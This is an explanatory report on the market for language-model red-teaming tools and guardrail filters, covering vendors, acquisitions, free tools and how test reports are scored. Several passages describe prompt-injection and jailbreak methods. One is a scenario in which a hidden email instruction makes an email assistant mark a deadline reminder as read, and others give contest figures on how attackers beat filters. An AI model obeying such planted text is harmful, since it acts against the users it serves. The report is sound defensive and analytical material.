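# The Market for Language Model Security Testing and Guardrail Products

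## What do these products do, and which attacks are they meant to stop?

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next token (a word or a piece of one) and appending it. Companies build these models into customer-service chats, coding tools and email assistants, and an outsider can sometimes make such a system misbehave by getting the right text into its input. Vendors and open-source projects offer two main kinds of product to defend against this. *Automated red teaming* is software that generates attacks on a model or application, judges the responses and reports the failures. It is named after security exercises in which a hired team plays the attacker. A *guardrail* is a separate filter that inspects a model's inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block, change or flag them. Vendors also sell guardrails as "AI firewalls" or "AI gateways".

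### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

An application builds its input to the model, called the prompt, by joining pieces of text. One piece holds the standing instructions of the company that runs the application, and another holds the user's request. The prompt may also include material the request calls for, such as a web page or the morning's emails, which strangers may have written. The model receives all of it as a single sequence of tokens. Developers add markers to label where each piece came from, and they train models to give some labels more weight than others. But the markers are themselves tokens in the same sequence, and nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat text marked "data" as data rather than instructions.

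Prompt injection resembles an older software flaw called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into, say, a username box, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the username separately, so that the database never runs the username as code. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped for a similar interface to language models that would take instructions and data separately. Seven months later he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), still describes the two flaws as similar. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National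 Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison dangerous, because SQL injection has a proper fix and prompt injection may never get one.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers some evidence for this diagnosis. It trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity to measure which speaker a model attributes a piece of text to. Wording mattered more than labels, so a model can take text that sounds like a user's request to be one even when it is marked as outside content. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. An ordinary model also gives a word the same numerical representation in an instruction as in a document. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that gives the word a different representation in each, and models changed in this way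 were better at separating instructions from documents.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes a harder problem that better separation would not solve. Ordinary correspondence often contains legitimate requests. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. An assistant that handles refunds should act on the email if the approval is real but not if the sender made it up, and the text is identical in both cases. Ignoring all such claims would block honest requests, but accepting them would let an attacker justify an action by inventing the right claim. The argument is informal and rules out only a perfect fixed rule, so a filter could still stop most attacks while holding up few honest messages.

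### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A *jailbreak* is a user input that gets a model to do something its developer or deployer has forbidden, such as writing abuse or giving instructions for making a weapon. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is *direct* when the attacker types it into the system, as when a visitor to a translation website gets the service to do something other than translate. It is *indirect* when the model reads it in a document, web page or email. David C gives the example of a CV containing hidden instructions for a recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate.

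People use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" loosely. NIST treats a jailbreak as one kind of "direct prompting attack", and Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The categories do overlap (a visitor who overrides a shop chatbot's instructions to make it swear has arguably done both). For a buyer, it is more useful to know who is attacking whom. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak or a direct injection, while in an indirect injection the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim.

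Jon Cefalu reported the first case of prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. That September, Riley Goodside posted examples that worked against OpenAI's GPT-3, and Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" the next day. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form against Microsoft's Bing chat in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They also foresaw that an assistant able to both read and send email could spread a malicious message from inbox to inbox, like a computer worm.

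### An email assistant reads the wrong message

Suppose an office manager asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The assistant is an *agent*, a model that can act through tools, in this case by searching the mailbox, marking messages as read and sending replies. One message, from an outside sender, contains a hidden instruction to mark a different message, a reminder about a contract deadline, as read. The scenario is adapted from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which describes a public competition with 41 such set-ups, designed with the UK AI Security Institute and several large AI developers.

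The application fetches the messages and joins them to the manager's request. The model processes the combined text and produces a summary and a call to the "mark as read" tool, which the application runs. The manager sees a sensible summary, never notices the reminder, and misses the deadline. The attacker needed only the office's email address and didn't have to break into any system.

A test before launch could have found this. In *AI security testing*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, advises testers to send attacks by the same route that untrusted text takes in normal use, with the usual filters switched on. Here that means emailing planted instructions to a test inbox rather than typing them into the chat window. The summary may not show whether the attack succeeded, so the tester also has to check the mailbox to see whether the reminder's status has changed.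 Because a model's output varies from run to run, one clean result proves little, and OWASP recommends running the test several times.

A guardrail could have blocked the attack at two points. It could have scanned each message before the model received it and withheld the one with hidden instructions. Or it could have checked the tool call before the application ran it and blocked it, because summarizing messages doesn't require marking any as read. If the manager had also asked the assistant to tidy the inbox, that call would have been much harder to recognize as part of an attack. A filter that checked only the final answer would probably have found nothing wrong.

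The deployer could also address this without either product, by withholding any tool that changes the mailbox while the assistant processes mail from strangers. David C recommends this kind of limit, on the principle that a model handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person.

Such attacks already occur. In 2025 Microsoft issued a vulnerability notice for an email-based prompt injection against its Copilot assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both AI assistants and their human users.

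### Why tools and data raise the stakes

The same model poses less risk without tools or access to the mailbox. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot that only answers questions gets only text. Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, concludes that a company deploying such a chatbot need not worry about jailbreaks, because the user could have obtained the same text from a public chatbot or a freely downloadable model. Schulhoff founded HackAPrompt, an early prompt injection competition, and sells security courses and testing, so he knows the industry from the inside but also competes with other vendors in it.

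A chatbot can cause harm even if it can only read and write text. OWASP mentions a car dealer's chatbot that a user talks into quoting a price, and asks whether the quote would bind the dealer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a chatbot whose false legal advice leads users into court sanctions, with no attacker involved. Greshake and colleagues warned that a chatbot that can only read web pages may still give its user a summary that an attacker has distorted.

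The worst case is far more serious with an agent, though. David C tells designers to assume that an attacker can do whatever the agent's tools allow, which could mean sending the customer list to a stranger if the agent has access to company data, or planting a backdoor in the company's software if it writes code. Agents are also harder to restrict. Schulhoff argues that it is easier to tell a model never to do something than to do it only sometimes. A chatbot can refuse every question about bombs, but an email assistant has to send email to be useful, so it can refuse only some requests.

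### Who buys, who sells and who checks

The typical buyer is a company's chief information security officer, the executive responsible for its computer security. In Schulhoff's account of the sale, which he admits is somewhat speculative, a vendor runs automated red teaming against the company's chatbot, shows the officer a list of alarming failures, and offers a guardrail meant to stop them. Many testing tools are not part of a guardrail sale, however, and they vary in what they do. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources and found that 18 could run tests directly against a model, while five only assisted human testers, for instance by generating prompts.

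The idea of a guardrail is as old as the term "prompt injection". In September 2022, Willison recorded suggestions to detect attacks with a second AI prompt, along with an example of an attack that also fooled the detector. Products came a little later. Microsoft had a filter called Prompt Shields by 2024, and NIST listed garak and PyRIT among the open-source testing tools in March 2025.

Four roles recur in this market:

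- The *model developer* trains a model and supplies it to others.
- The *deployer* builds a model into a product or uses it in its work. In the email example, the firm that made the assistant and the office that uses it are both deployers.
- The *product vendor* supplies the testing tool or the guardrail.
- The *auditor* examines a system and reports to someone who will rely on the result, such as a customer or a regulator.

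One company can hold several of these roles. Microsoft, for example, develops models, deploys them in Copilot and supplies Prompt Shields. But the roles differ in what they control. The developer decides how to train the model, and the deployer decides which tools and data it can access, while a vendor usually controls neither.

### How to read the numbers

*Attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that succeed, or of attack goals that are achieved. *Detection rate* is the share of attacks that a guardrail flags, and *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

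*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants emailed a simulated assistant protected by various filters and tried to make it send an unauthorised message. The attackers' success rate depends heavily on whether one counts attempts or teams. In the main phase, about 3,000 of some 371,000 submissions, or less than 1%, evaded the filter and triggered exactly the right action. But in one of the harder settings, where the attacker had to extract a confidential figure from another email, 60% of the teams that took on a text-classifier filter eventually beat it, and about 17% beat all the filters stacked together.

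The organisers also replayed the 25,323 main-phase emails that had triggered the tool. The text classifier detected 60% of them, and a language model prompted to act as judge detected 99%. Neither flagged any of the harmless synthetic emails in the comparison. False positives matter because a filter could detect every attack by flagging everything, and because harmless mail vastly outnumbers attacks. In an office that receives 10,000 harmless emails a day, a filter with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 100 of them.

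A *static test* uses a fixed set of attacks that someone wrote before examining the defence. In an *adaptive test*, the attacker sees how the defence responds and adjusts the attack. The email contest was adaptive, since participants knew which filter they faced and got feedback on every submission. A defence can pass a static test and fail an adaptive one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian report that attacks on an email assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time in a static test, but 96.7% of the time when an automated attacker reworked the context around its request.

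Persistence alone can explain part of such a gap. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through at least once, even without learning from earlier attempts. Real attackers also learn from failed attempts. In the main phase of the contest, the teams that beat the text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, and those that beat the judge model made 506.

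## Who makes the products, who owns the makers, and what is free?

In late 2026, four groups of companies supply testing tools and guardrails: specialist startups, established security companies, cloud providers and model developers. The groups overlap, and larger companies keep buying the startups. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, an online directory, listed 17 guardrail products on 20 November 2026. Six belong to companies that bought the original makers. Only two, from Lasso Security and NeuralTrust, are commercial products of startups that are still independent. The directory leaves out some startups, including the well-funded HiddenLayer, so the real share of independents is somewhat higher.

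### Who sells what

Investors are still backing specialist startups, three of which announced a total of $180 million in funding in the first three days of September 2026. HiddenLayer raised $100 million and plans to spend part of it on protecting AI coding agents while they run, according to Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*. AIR Security launched publicly with $50 million and a "firewall" that examines the add-ons an agent uses, such as plugins and MCP servers (programs that connect a model to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol). The firewall checks for malicious instructions, excessive permissions and risks in the software supply chain, according to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*. Lasso raised $30 million. Much of this money is going into products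 for agents rather than chatbots, which makes sense because a hijacked agent can do much more damage.

The startups vary widely in size and origin. *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), a directory maintained by the vendor Prompt Security, lists ActiveFence with $140 million in funding and Adversa AI with $50,000. ActiveFence began in 2018 and became known for detecting hate speech, fraud and disinformation on online platforms. Adversa AI has tested machine-learning systems since 2019, before most companies used language models.

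The established security companies sell firewalls and software that protects laptops, servers and networks. Most of the large ones entered this market by buying a startup, but Akamai, Cloudflare and Fortinet also sell filters under their own brands. Akamai and Cloudflare already carry their customers' web traffic, so they can inspect prompts as they pass through. Fortinet sells a gateway that customers run on their own machines, and in October 2026 it announced a cloud version for companies that already own its firewalls.

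Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power and access to models, and each offers a filter in the same account:

- *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* detects prompt attacks, blocks topics that the deployer has ruled out, removes personal data and checks answers for made-up content.
- *Azure Prompt Shields* looks for attacks in users' prompts and in documents. For some agents it can also scan what a tool sends back, though Microsoft still calls that feature a preview.
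- *Google Model Armor* screens prompts, responses and agents' interactions for attacks, leaks of sensitive data and malicious links.

Amazon's and Google's filters also work with models from other companies. A deployer that already rents its model from one of these three would naturally compare a startup's product with the built-in filter, which needs no new supplier and little new setup.

Model developers mostly train their models to resist attacks, but some also supply separate products. Meta gives away several classifiers that other companies can use as guardrails. OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it would buy the testing company Promptfoo (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Anthropic bought the security startup Opaque Systems in October 2026. Its technology, which Kovacs (2026) describes as a way for AI systems to use sensitive data while the hardware keeps that data protected, neither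 tests for attacks nor filters them.

Some recent buyers come from outside the security industry. Anaconda, which distributes software for data scientists, has bought Enkrypt AI to add security and compliance features to its development platform, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, announced in September 2026 that it was buying Guardrails AI. Both companies sell AI software, so they can build the acquired technology into their own products as well as sell it.

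### What the buyers paid

Published prices for the same acquisition can differ by more than $100 million. *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, an autumn 2025 post by the technology advisory firm Forrester, gives prices for eight acquisitions, and four of the buyers have published their own figures. F5's announced price for CalypsoAI, $180 million, matches Forrester's. But Forrester put the price of Lakera at about $300 million, while the buyer, Check Point, reported paying about $190 million in "net cash".

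Some of the gap comes from what each figure counts. In its annual report, Palo Alto Networks (2025) put the price of Protect AI at $634.5 million, with $607.4 million in cash and $27.1 million in share awards. It issued $106.5 million in awards to replace those that Protect AI's staff held, but accounting rules treat most of that sum as pay for future work, not as part of the price. Counting all of it would give $713.9 million. CrowdStrike likewise left awards for future work out of its figure for Pangea, along with $9.4 million in cash that Pangea already held. Check Point's "net cash" figure for Lakera leaves out the cash Lakera held and any payment in shares, which may explain part of the difference there.

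For other deals, the only prices come from press reports or analysts. SentinelOne announced that it would pay for Prompt Security in cash and stock but gave no amount, and Calcalist's *This is our AI advantage* put the deal at $250 million. CrowdStrike's latest purchases, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode, cost $495 million together, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026). Fiddler probably accounts for roughly $400 million of that. Check Point bought three more companies in early 2026, including Cyata, whose product controls AI agents. SecurityWeek relayed a press estimate of about $150 million for all three, including $85 million for a company in another line of business.

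In the table, "disclosed" means the buyer published the price, "reported" means a news outlet or analyst gave it, and "estimated" means the source called it an estimate. The dates are completion dates where the buyer or a directory gives one, and announcement dates otherwise.

| Date | Buyer | Company bought | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 (announced) | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500M | Estimated, Forrester |
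| May 2025 (announced) | Tenable | Apex Security | About $105M | Reported, Forrester |
| 22 July 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $634.5M | Disclosed, Palo Alto Networks |
| August 2025 (announced) | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | $250M | Reported, Calcalist |
| September 2025 (announced) | Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350M | Reported, Forrester |
| 26 September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | $222.7M | Disclosed, CrowdStrike |
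| 29 September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180M | Disclosed, F5 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | About $190M net cash | Disclosed, Check Point |
| Early 2026 | Check Point | Cyata | Part of about $150M for three companies | Reported, SecurityWeek |
| February 2026 | Proofpoint | Acuvity | No figure | Prompt Security |
| 9 March 2026 (announced) | OpenAI | Promptfoo | No figure | Infosecurity Magazine |
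| 5 August 2026 (reported) | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | No figure | SecurityInfoWatch |
| 8 September 2026 (announced) | Harvey | Guardrails AI | No figure | Agent Security Index |
| 3 November 2026 (announced) | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | $495M together | Reported, Deutscher |

The eight deals Forrester lists total about $2.4 billion, using the buyers' own figures where they exist. That is modest for the security industry. Google paid $32 billion for one cloud security company, Wiz, in a deal that closed in March 2026.

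A buyer may pay a high price for reasons other than the quality of the technology. In its accounts, CrowdStrike assigned $13.2 million of the price it paid for Pangea, about 6%, to the technology. It recorded nearly all the rest as goodwill, which is what remains of a price after the buyer has accounted for everything it can value separately. CrowdStrike attributed the goodwill mainly to Pangea's staff, planned growth in new markets and the expected benefits of combining the two businesses. The split is preliminary. Lopsided splits are common when a large company buys a young one. When CrowdStrike bought Adaptive Shield, a startup in another field, in 2024, it valued the technology at 11% of the price.

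Forrester describes the companies buying AI security startups as racing for talent and speed, and wanting above all to avoid being "the only major player without an AI security story". The startups' reasons to sell included tight security budgets and the cost of meeting different countries' rules on where data and suppliers may be located.

### Which tools are free, and which still have a maintainer?

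Anyone can download and run the best-known free tools, which include both testing tools and guardrails.

| Tool | Maker | Licence | Purpose | Owner or status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Nvidia | Apache 2.0 | Sends a large set of known attacks to a model and scores the responses | Nvidia |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | A toolkit for writing automated attacks, including ones that run over several messages | Microsoft |
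| Promptfoo | Promptfoo | MIT | Tests prompts, models and whole applications, and generates attacks on them | OpenAI announced its purchase in March 2026 |
| NeMo Guardrails | Nvidia | Apache 2.0 | Lets a deployer program rules for topics, safety and jailbreaks | Nvidia |
| LLM Guard | Protect AI | MIT | Scans inputs and outputs for attacks, personal data and toxic text | Archived in July 2026 |
| Llama Guard | Meta | Llama licence | Classifies prompts and responses by type of harm | Meta |
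| Prompt Guard | Meta | Llama licence | Classifies text as a likely jailbreak or prompt injection | Meta |

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone use, change and resell the code. Meta's own Llama licence lets most businesses use the models for free, but it restricts some uses and requires the very largest companies to ask for permission. Agent Security Index counts Meta's tools as open source, although the Llama licence is too restrictive to meet the usual definition.

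LLM Guard, a free toolkit made by Protect AI, has had no new release since Palo Alto Networks bought the company. Cankurt's *LLM Guard* describes 15 scanners for inputs and 20 for outputs, and reports about 3,200 "stars" (bookmarks by users) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The last release came out in May 2025, and the purchase was completed that July. RTTNews' *Palo Alto Networks Finalizes Acquisition Of Protect AI* (2025) reported that Protect AI's technology would go into Prisma AIRS, a paid platform with its own testing and filtering. The LLM Guard project became read-only on 9 July 2026. Palo Alto Networks had little commercial reason to keep improving a free alternative to its own product, though the order of events doesn't prove that this was why development stopped.

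Existing installations of LLM Guard still run, and Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post on Grepture's company blog that also recommends alternatives, notes that new users can still install it. But nobody at the project will fix bugs or security holes any more. Protect AI's detection models have no maintainer either, so they won't be updated to detect new kinds of attack. Unlike most abandoned software, an abandoned filter gets worse at its job as attackers change their methods. It also keeps running without an error message when it lets an attack through, so users may not notice.

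The MIT licence allows copies, so an outside developer has published one called *LLM Guard Rails*, promising fast security patches and regular bug fixes. This helps deployers who can't switch quickly, but they have to trust a new and less familiar maintainer with software that reads every prompt and response.

Five products in the directory have an open-source edition: LLM Guard, Vigil, Guardrails AI, and one each from Nvidia and Meta. Vigil's developer last updated its code in January 2024, and Harvey is taking over Guardrails AI. Nvidia and Meta make their money elsewhere and can afford to give guardrails away, but they have no obligation to keep doing so. A deployer that relies on any free filter should check the date of its last release and know who on its own staff would replace it.

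### How the sellers make money

Security companies mostly sell subscriptions. These brought in 54% of Palo Alto Networks' revenue in the year to July 2025, and support contracts another 27%. CrowdStrike reports that its subscriptions typically last one to three years and that customers can cancel most of them early only for cause. Those figures cover all of each company's products, but a guardrail bought on similar terms would commit a deployer for much longer than it takes attackers to find new methods.

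Cloud providers typically charge by the amount of text their filters scan, which can discourage the checks that matter most against indirect prompt injection. Suppose 1,000 employees each make one request a day for an assistant to summarise 50 emails. A filter that reads only the requests performs 1,000 checks a day, while one that also reads the emails performs 51,000. A deployer trying to cut its bill would therefore be tempted to stop scanning the emails, which are where a stranger would plant an attack.

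Another approach is to give away part of a product and charge for the rest. Cloudflare offers all its customers a feature that finds where their websites use language models. Only customers on its Enterprise plan can pay extra to detect prompt injection in traffic to those models. Guardrails AI offers a free framework alongside a commercial product, and the developer of the free LLM Guard Rails offers its users "personalized assistance". Even a free tool that earns nothing can bring a startup users and a reputation, which help it attract investors or a buyer.

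Bundling has become more important as established companies have bought startups. SentinelOne has built Prompt Security into its Singularity platform. Lakera Guard is now Check Point AI Guardrails, with a higher tier that also finds a company's agents and assesses their risks. In December 2025, CrowdStrike made AI detection and response, Pangea's line of business, generally available under its Falcon brand (CrowdStrike, 2025).

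A bundle is convenient because the deployer gets one contract and one screen for alerts, from a supplier its security staff already know. Forrester presents bundling as good for buyers, but warns that integration takes time and advises them to ask whether AI security is included in the existing price or charged separately. Bundling can also hurt product quality, because a company that gets a filter with software it already pays for may never compare it with others, and a specialist with a better filter has to persuade the company to pay for something it seems to have already.

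Suppliers also sell testing as consulting. Human testers charge for the time they spend attacking a system and writing up the results, and many suppliers combine their work with automated tools. OWASP's *Red Teaming & Evaluation* page includes a guide to choosing suppliers of human and automated testing. A test can also lead to the sale of a guardrail, as Schulhoff describes in his account of the sales pitch. CrowdStrike's latest deals, for Dreadnode and Fiddler, will bring testing and guardrails into one company. Dreadnode simulates attacks on agents, while Fiddler tests agents before launch and filters their traffic afterwards. CrowdStrike plans to feed the weaknesses that Dreadnode finds into its Falcon Guardian product, which will recommend improvements.

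### Why vendor counts and market estimates differ

Prompt Security's map showed 457 vendors in October 2026, while the Agent Security Index directory listed 17 products a month later. Both counts can be right because they cover different kinds of products. All 17 products in the directory are filters for language models. The map covers 14 categories, including tools that manage agents' accounts, review code written by AI or control which chatbots employees open in their browsers. 8Layers, one of the vendors on the map, mainly tracks the accounts and permissions of a company's staff and machines.

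Even a narrow label can cover quite different products. The map lists a company called A Security under "AI Red Teaming", but the description is of AI agents that look for ways into a customer's computer systems. That is mostly using AI to do the red teaming, whereas a deployer worried about its chatbot needs the chatbot itself tested. CSET defined the category differently again, counting tools that only help human testers among its 23 red-teaming resources.

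Neither list is limited to active, independent companies. The map still included Acuvity eight months after Proofpoint bought it, as well as a startup with no revenue and three trial customers. The directory includes both LLM Guard and Vigil. The map's broad definition explains its high total better than Prompt Security's self-interest does. Prompt Security is a vendor owned by SentinelOne, and a large map makes its field look important, but the map also publicizes hundreds of possible competitors, and anyone can check its entries.

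Estimates of the market's size in dollars are harder to check. Market-research firms sell most of them, and vendors quote them to investors and customers. The large sellers don't publish the sales figures needed to verify them. Palo Alto Networks reports revenue by region and for products, subscriptions and support, but not for AI security. SentinelOne does report recurring revenue from AI security, which tripled by mid-2026 according to Calcalist's *SentinelOne's $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples*, but that figure includes other products besides Prompt Security.

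The startups' own sales were probably small when they were bought. F5 expected CalypsoAI to have no material effect on its revenue, and CrowdStrike reported that Pangea had no material effect on its results. Both buyers are large companies, so an "immaterial" amount could still be millions of dollars. As more of these products are sold in bundles, revenue estimates will increasingly depend on the analyst's assumptions. If a customer pays $1 million a year for a security platform that includes a filter with a list price of $50,000, an analyst could reasonably count $50,000 as guardrail revenue, or nothing if the customer never switches the filter on. An analyst with a broad enough definition of "AI security" could count the whole million.

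## How does an attack-testing tool work, and what does its report show?

Most testing tools automate the same sequence of steps, regardless of owner or price. They differ in how they carry out each step, and those choices can change the headline number in a report from 2% to 87% for the same system.

### A test run from connection to report

Suppose a tester wants to check the email assistant from the first section. A run would go roughly like this:

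1. Connect to the target. The tester gives the tool the address of a test copy of the assistant, with its own inbox. Some tests connect only to the underlying model, which leaves out the application's filters and tools.
2. Choose goals. A goal is a particular failure to look for, such as marking a message as read because an outsider asked for it.
3. Generate or select attacks. The tool takes them from a library or has a language model write new ones for this assistant.
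4. Vary them. The tool might translate or rephrase an attack, or move it from a message into an attached document.
5. Send them, usually several times each. In an adaptive test, a second language model reads each response and writes the next attempt.
6. Judge the responses. A keyword search, a classifier or another language model decides whether each attack achieved its goal.
7. Score and report. The tool counts the successes, groups them by type of weakness and saves the transcripts.

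garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, Microsoft's guide to PyRIT and Promptfoo's *Architecture* describe the same sequence under different names.

| Step | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect | Generators | Targets | Targets |
| Choose goals and attacks | Probes, each aimed at a particular weakness | Datasets of prompts and templates | Plugins, each of which writes attacks for one type of weakness |
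| Vary | Buffs | Converters | Strategies |
| Send | Probes, run by a "harness" | Attacks, in one message or over several | A client program that can refine its attacks after each response |
| Judge | Detectors | Scorers | Graders, usually language models |
| Report | A web page, a full log and a separate log of successful attacks | A database of conversations, scores and results | A summary with the type of flaw, its severity and suggested fixes |

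garak is the closest of the three to a ready-made scan. It has more than 190 probes, and unless the user chooses otherwise, garak runs all the active ones and collects five responses to each prompt. CSET classed it as a "benchmark-style" tool, convenient to run but tied to a fixed set of prompts. That is now only partly true, since the current version also includes adaptive probes.

PyRIT is more like a kit of parts, which Microsoft compares to Lego bricks. Its targets can include systems other than models. To test indirect prompt injection, for example, PyRIT can plant a document in a company's file storage and then ask the assistant to read it. PyRIT keeps the results in its database, so a user who wants a report file has to export them, according to *PyRIT*, a help page for DefectDojo, which is software that tracks security flaws.

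Promptfoo does more to tailor attacks to the application. The user describes what the system is for, and this description guides the attacks, according to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*. The client program requests its first attacks from Promptfoo's cloud service, so a deployer testing a confidential system should check what information leaves its network.

Each tool also comes with assumptions about who is attacking and what could go wrong. CSET gives the example of a tool that tries to trick an office assistant into emailing out secrets. The test results would show little about whether the same assistant might destroy company systems without an attacker involved.

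### The judge can be wrong in both directions

Early versions of PyRIT judged responses by looking for fixed text, such as a secret password or the word "Sorry". That was too crude for complicated tests, so Microsoft began using language models as judges. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) reports that some of these judges marked off-topic or harmless replies as dangerous, and some missed harmful content when it came with polite language and disclaimers. To find out how common such errors were, Microsoft's red team and outside experts spent months writing and grading several hundred examples by hand.

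Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* compares ten judge set-ups with these human grades. The best five matched the human grades on 74% to 83% of responses, but the share of successful attacks they detected varied much more, from 55% to 98%. The most accurate judge detected 96%, but about a quarter of the successes it reported were wrong. Another detected only 70%, with about a tenth of its reported successes wrong. All five used versions of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer judges may well do better.

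Errors like these matter most when real successes are rare. Microsoft's figures imply that the most accurate judge wrongly counted about 28% of failed attacks as successes, and the more cautious one about 8%. If 2% of attacks on a system really succeeded, the first judge would report a success rate of about 30% and the second about 10%. The distortion would probably be smaller in practice, because the first judge counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, and a well-defended system mostly gives plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Still, a buyer who sees a low success rate should read some transcripts, since many of the reported successes may be false.

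Changing the judge model, its instructions or its "temperature" (a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary) can change the result. PyRIT therefore identifies each combination separately and keeps an accuracy record for each. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications* shows that users can replace the judge in that tool too. Two people with different judge settings could run identical attacks on identical systems and report different success rates.

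CSET found language-model judges in over half the tools it examined, but no discussion of their reliability in the documentation. Microsoft now publishes measurements of its judges' reliability, and garak publishes accuracy figures for some of its detectors. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, other detectors remain unmeasured, and language models supplied some of the "correct" answers used in the tests. Where garak has no accuracy figures for a detector, it calculates the margin of error beside a success rate as if the detector were perfect, according to garak's *Reporting*, so the true uncertainty is larger than the printed one.

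One remedy is to combine judges. Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, the notes to a podcast with one of PyRIT's developers, gives the example of counting an attack as successful only if the model did not refuse and a judge found violent content. For new or ambiguous cases, it recommends human review because an automated judge that is 80% accurate can give "false confidence".

### What counts as a failure?

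Even a perfect judge needs a definition of failure, and some definitions are only loosely connected to harm. Some of garak's detectors check for a marker that the attack prompt instructs the model to include in its answer, so they miss harmful answers that leave it out. Others check for words on a list, which can't distinguish an insult from a quotation. garak's *reading the results* gives an example in which a list of offensive words matched 3 of 20 responses, which the tool reported as a 15% failure rate. garak can also run several detectors over the same responses, and each produces its own failure rate.

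The right definition depends on what the deployer allows. A medical service may need to discuss drug doses that a shop's chatbot should avoid. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a feature, still experimental in July 2026, that lets testers specify which behaviours to test for. The feature also checks whether the model will do the forbidden thing when asked directly. If it will, a successful jailbreak is not evidence that the attack works, because the model would have complied without it.

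A test can also fail to produce a result. The target may crash, or the model meant to write the attacks may refuse. *Reading the report*, part of Strands Agents' documentation for an agent-building toolkit, lists these cases as errors, separate from successful defences. Counting them as defences would make an unreliable system look secure.

### How one system can be 2% or 87% vulnerable

The first section's example of an attacker who makes 300 attempts follows from a general formula. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and so:

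P(at least one success in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 18% after ten attempts, 51% after 35, and 87% after 100.

Suppose a tester tries 50 different goals against a system, with 100 attempts at each, and 100 of the 5,000 attempts succeed. A report could truthfully give an attack success rate of 2%, the share of attempts that worked. If the successes are spread at random, the tester will have reached about 87% of the goals at least once, so another report could truthfully give that as the rate. A vendor selling the system would prefer the 2% figure, and one selling protection for it would prefer the 87% figure.

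The more useful figure depends on the harm and on how often an attacker can try. If a single success would leak the customer list, and a stranger can send the assistant 100 emails, 87% is closer to the real risk. If the worry is that an ordinary customer will occasionally get a rude answer, the rate per attempt is more informative. A deployer can also lower the risk without making the model more resistant by reducing *k*, for instance by suspending accounts that keep sending attacks.

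Real attempts are rarely independent, so it matters how successes are spread across prompts as well as how many there are. This is why garak also reports "hit@k", which estimates how often a prompt succeeds at least once in *k* tries. Suppose a tool sends five prompts five times each, and 5 of the 25 attempts succeed, for an overall rate of 20%. If every prompt succeeded exactly once, hit@5 is 100%. If one prompt succeeded all five times and the others never did, hit@5 is 20%, although an attacker who knew that prompt would succeed every time. The formula for independent attempts uses only the overall rate, so it gives 67% in both cases.

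Some tools attempt the same goal repeatedly. Promptfoo can keep refining an attack until it finds a flaw or reaches the maximum number of attempts, so a higher limit tends to produce more reported flaws. More attempts also give the judge more chances to mistake a failed attack for a success. Suppose a judge makes this mistake on 8% of failed attacks, and the tool makes up to ten attempts at a goal, stopping at the first apparent success. If the mistakes are independent, the tool has a 57% chance of reporting a breach in a system that resisted every attack.

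### If a tool always finds something, what has the buyer learned?

If every system fails eventually, the security officer in Schulhoff's account of a sale could have predicted the vendor's list of failures without a test. The formula supports this objection, since any *p* above zero makes success nearly certain with enough attempts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) also supports it, citing research suggesting that for any response a model has some chance of giving, some long enough prompt will draw it out.

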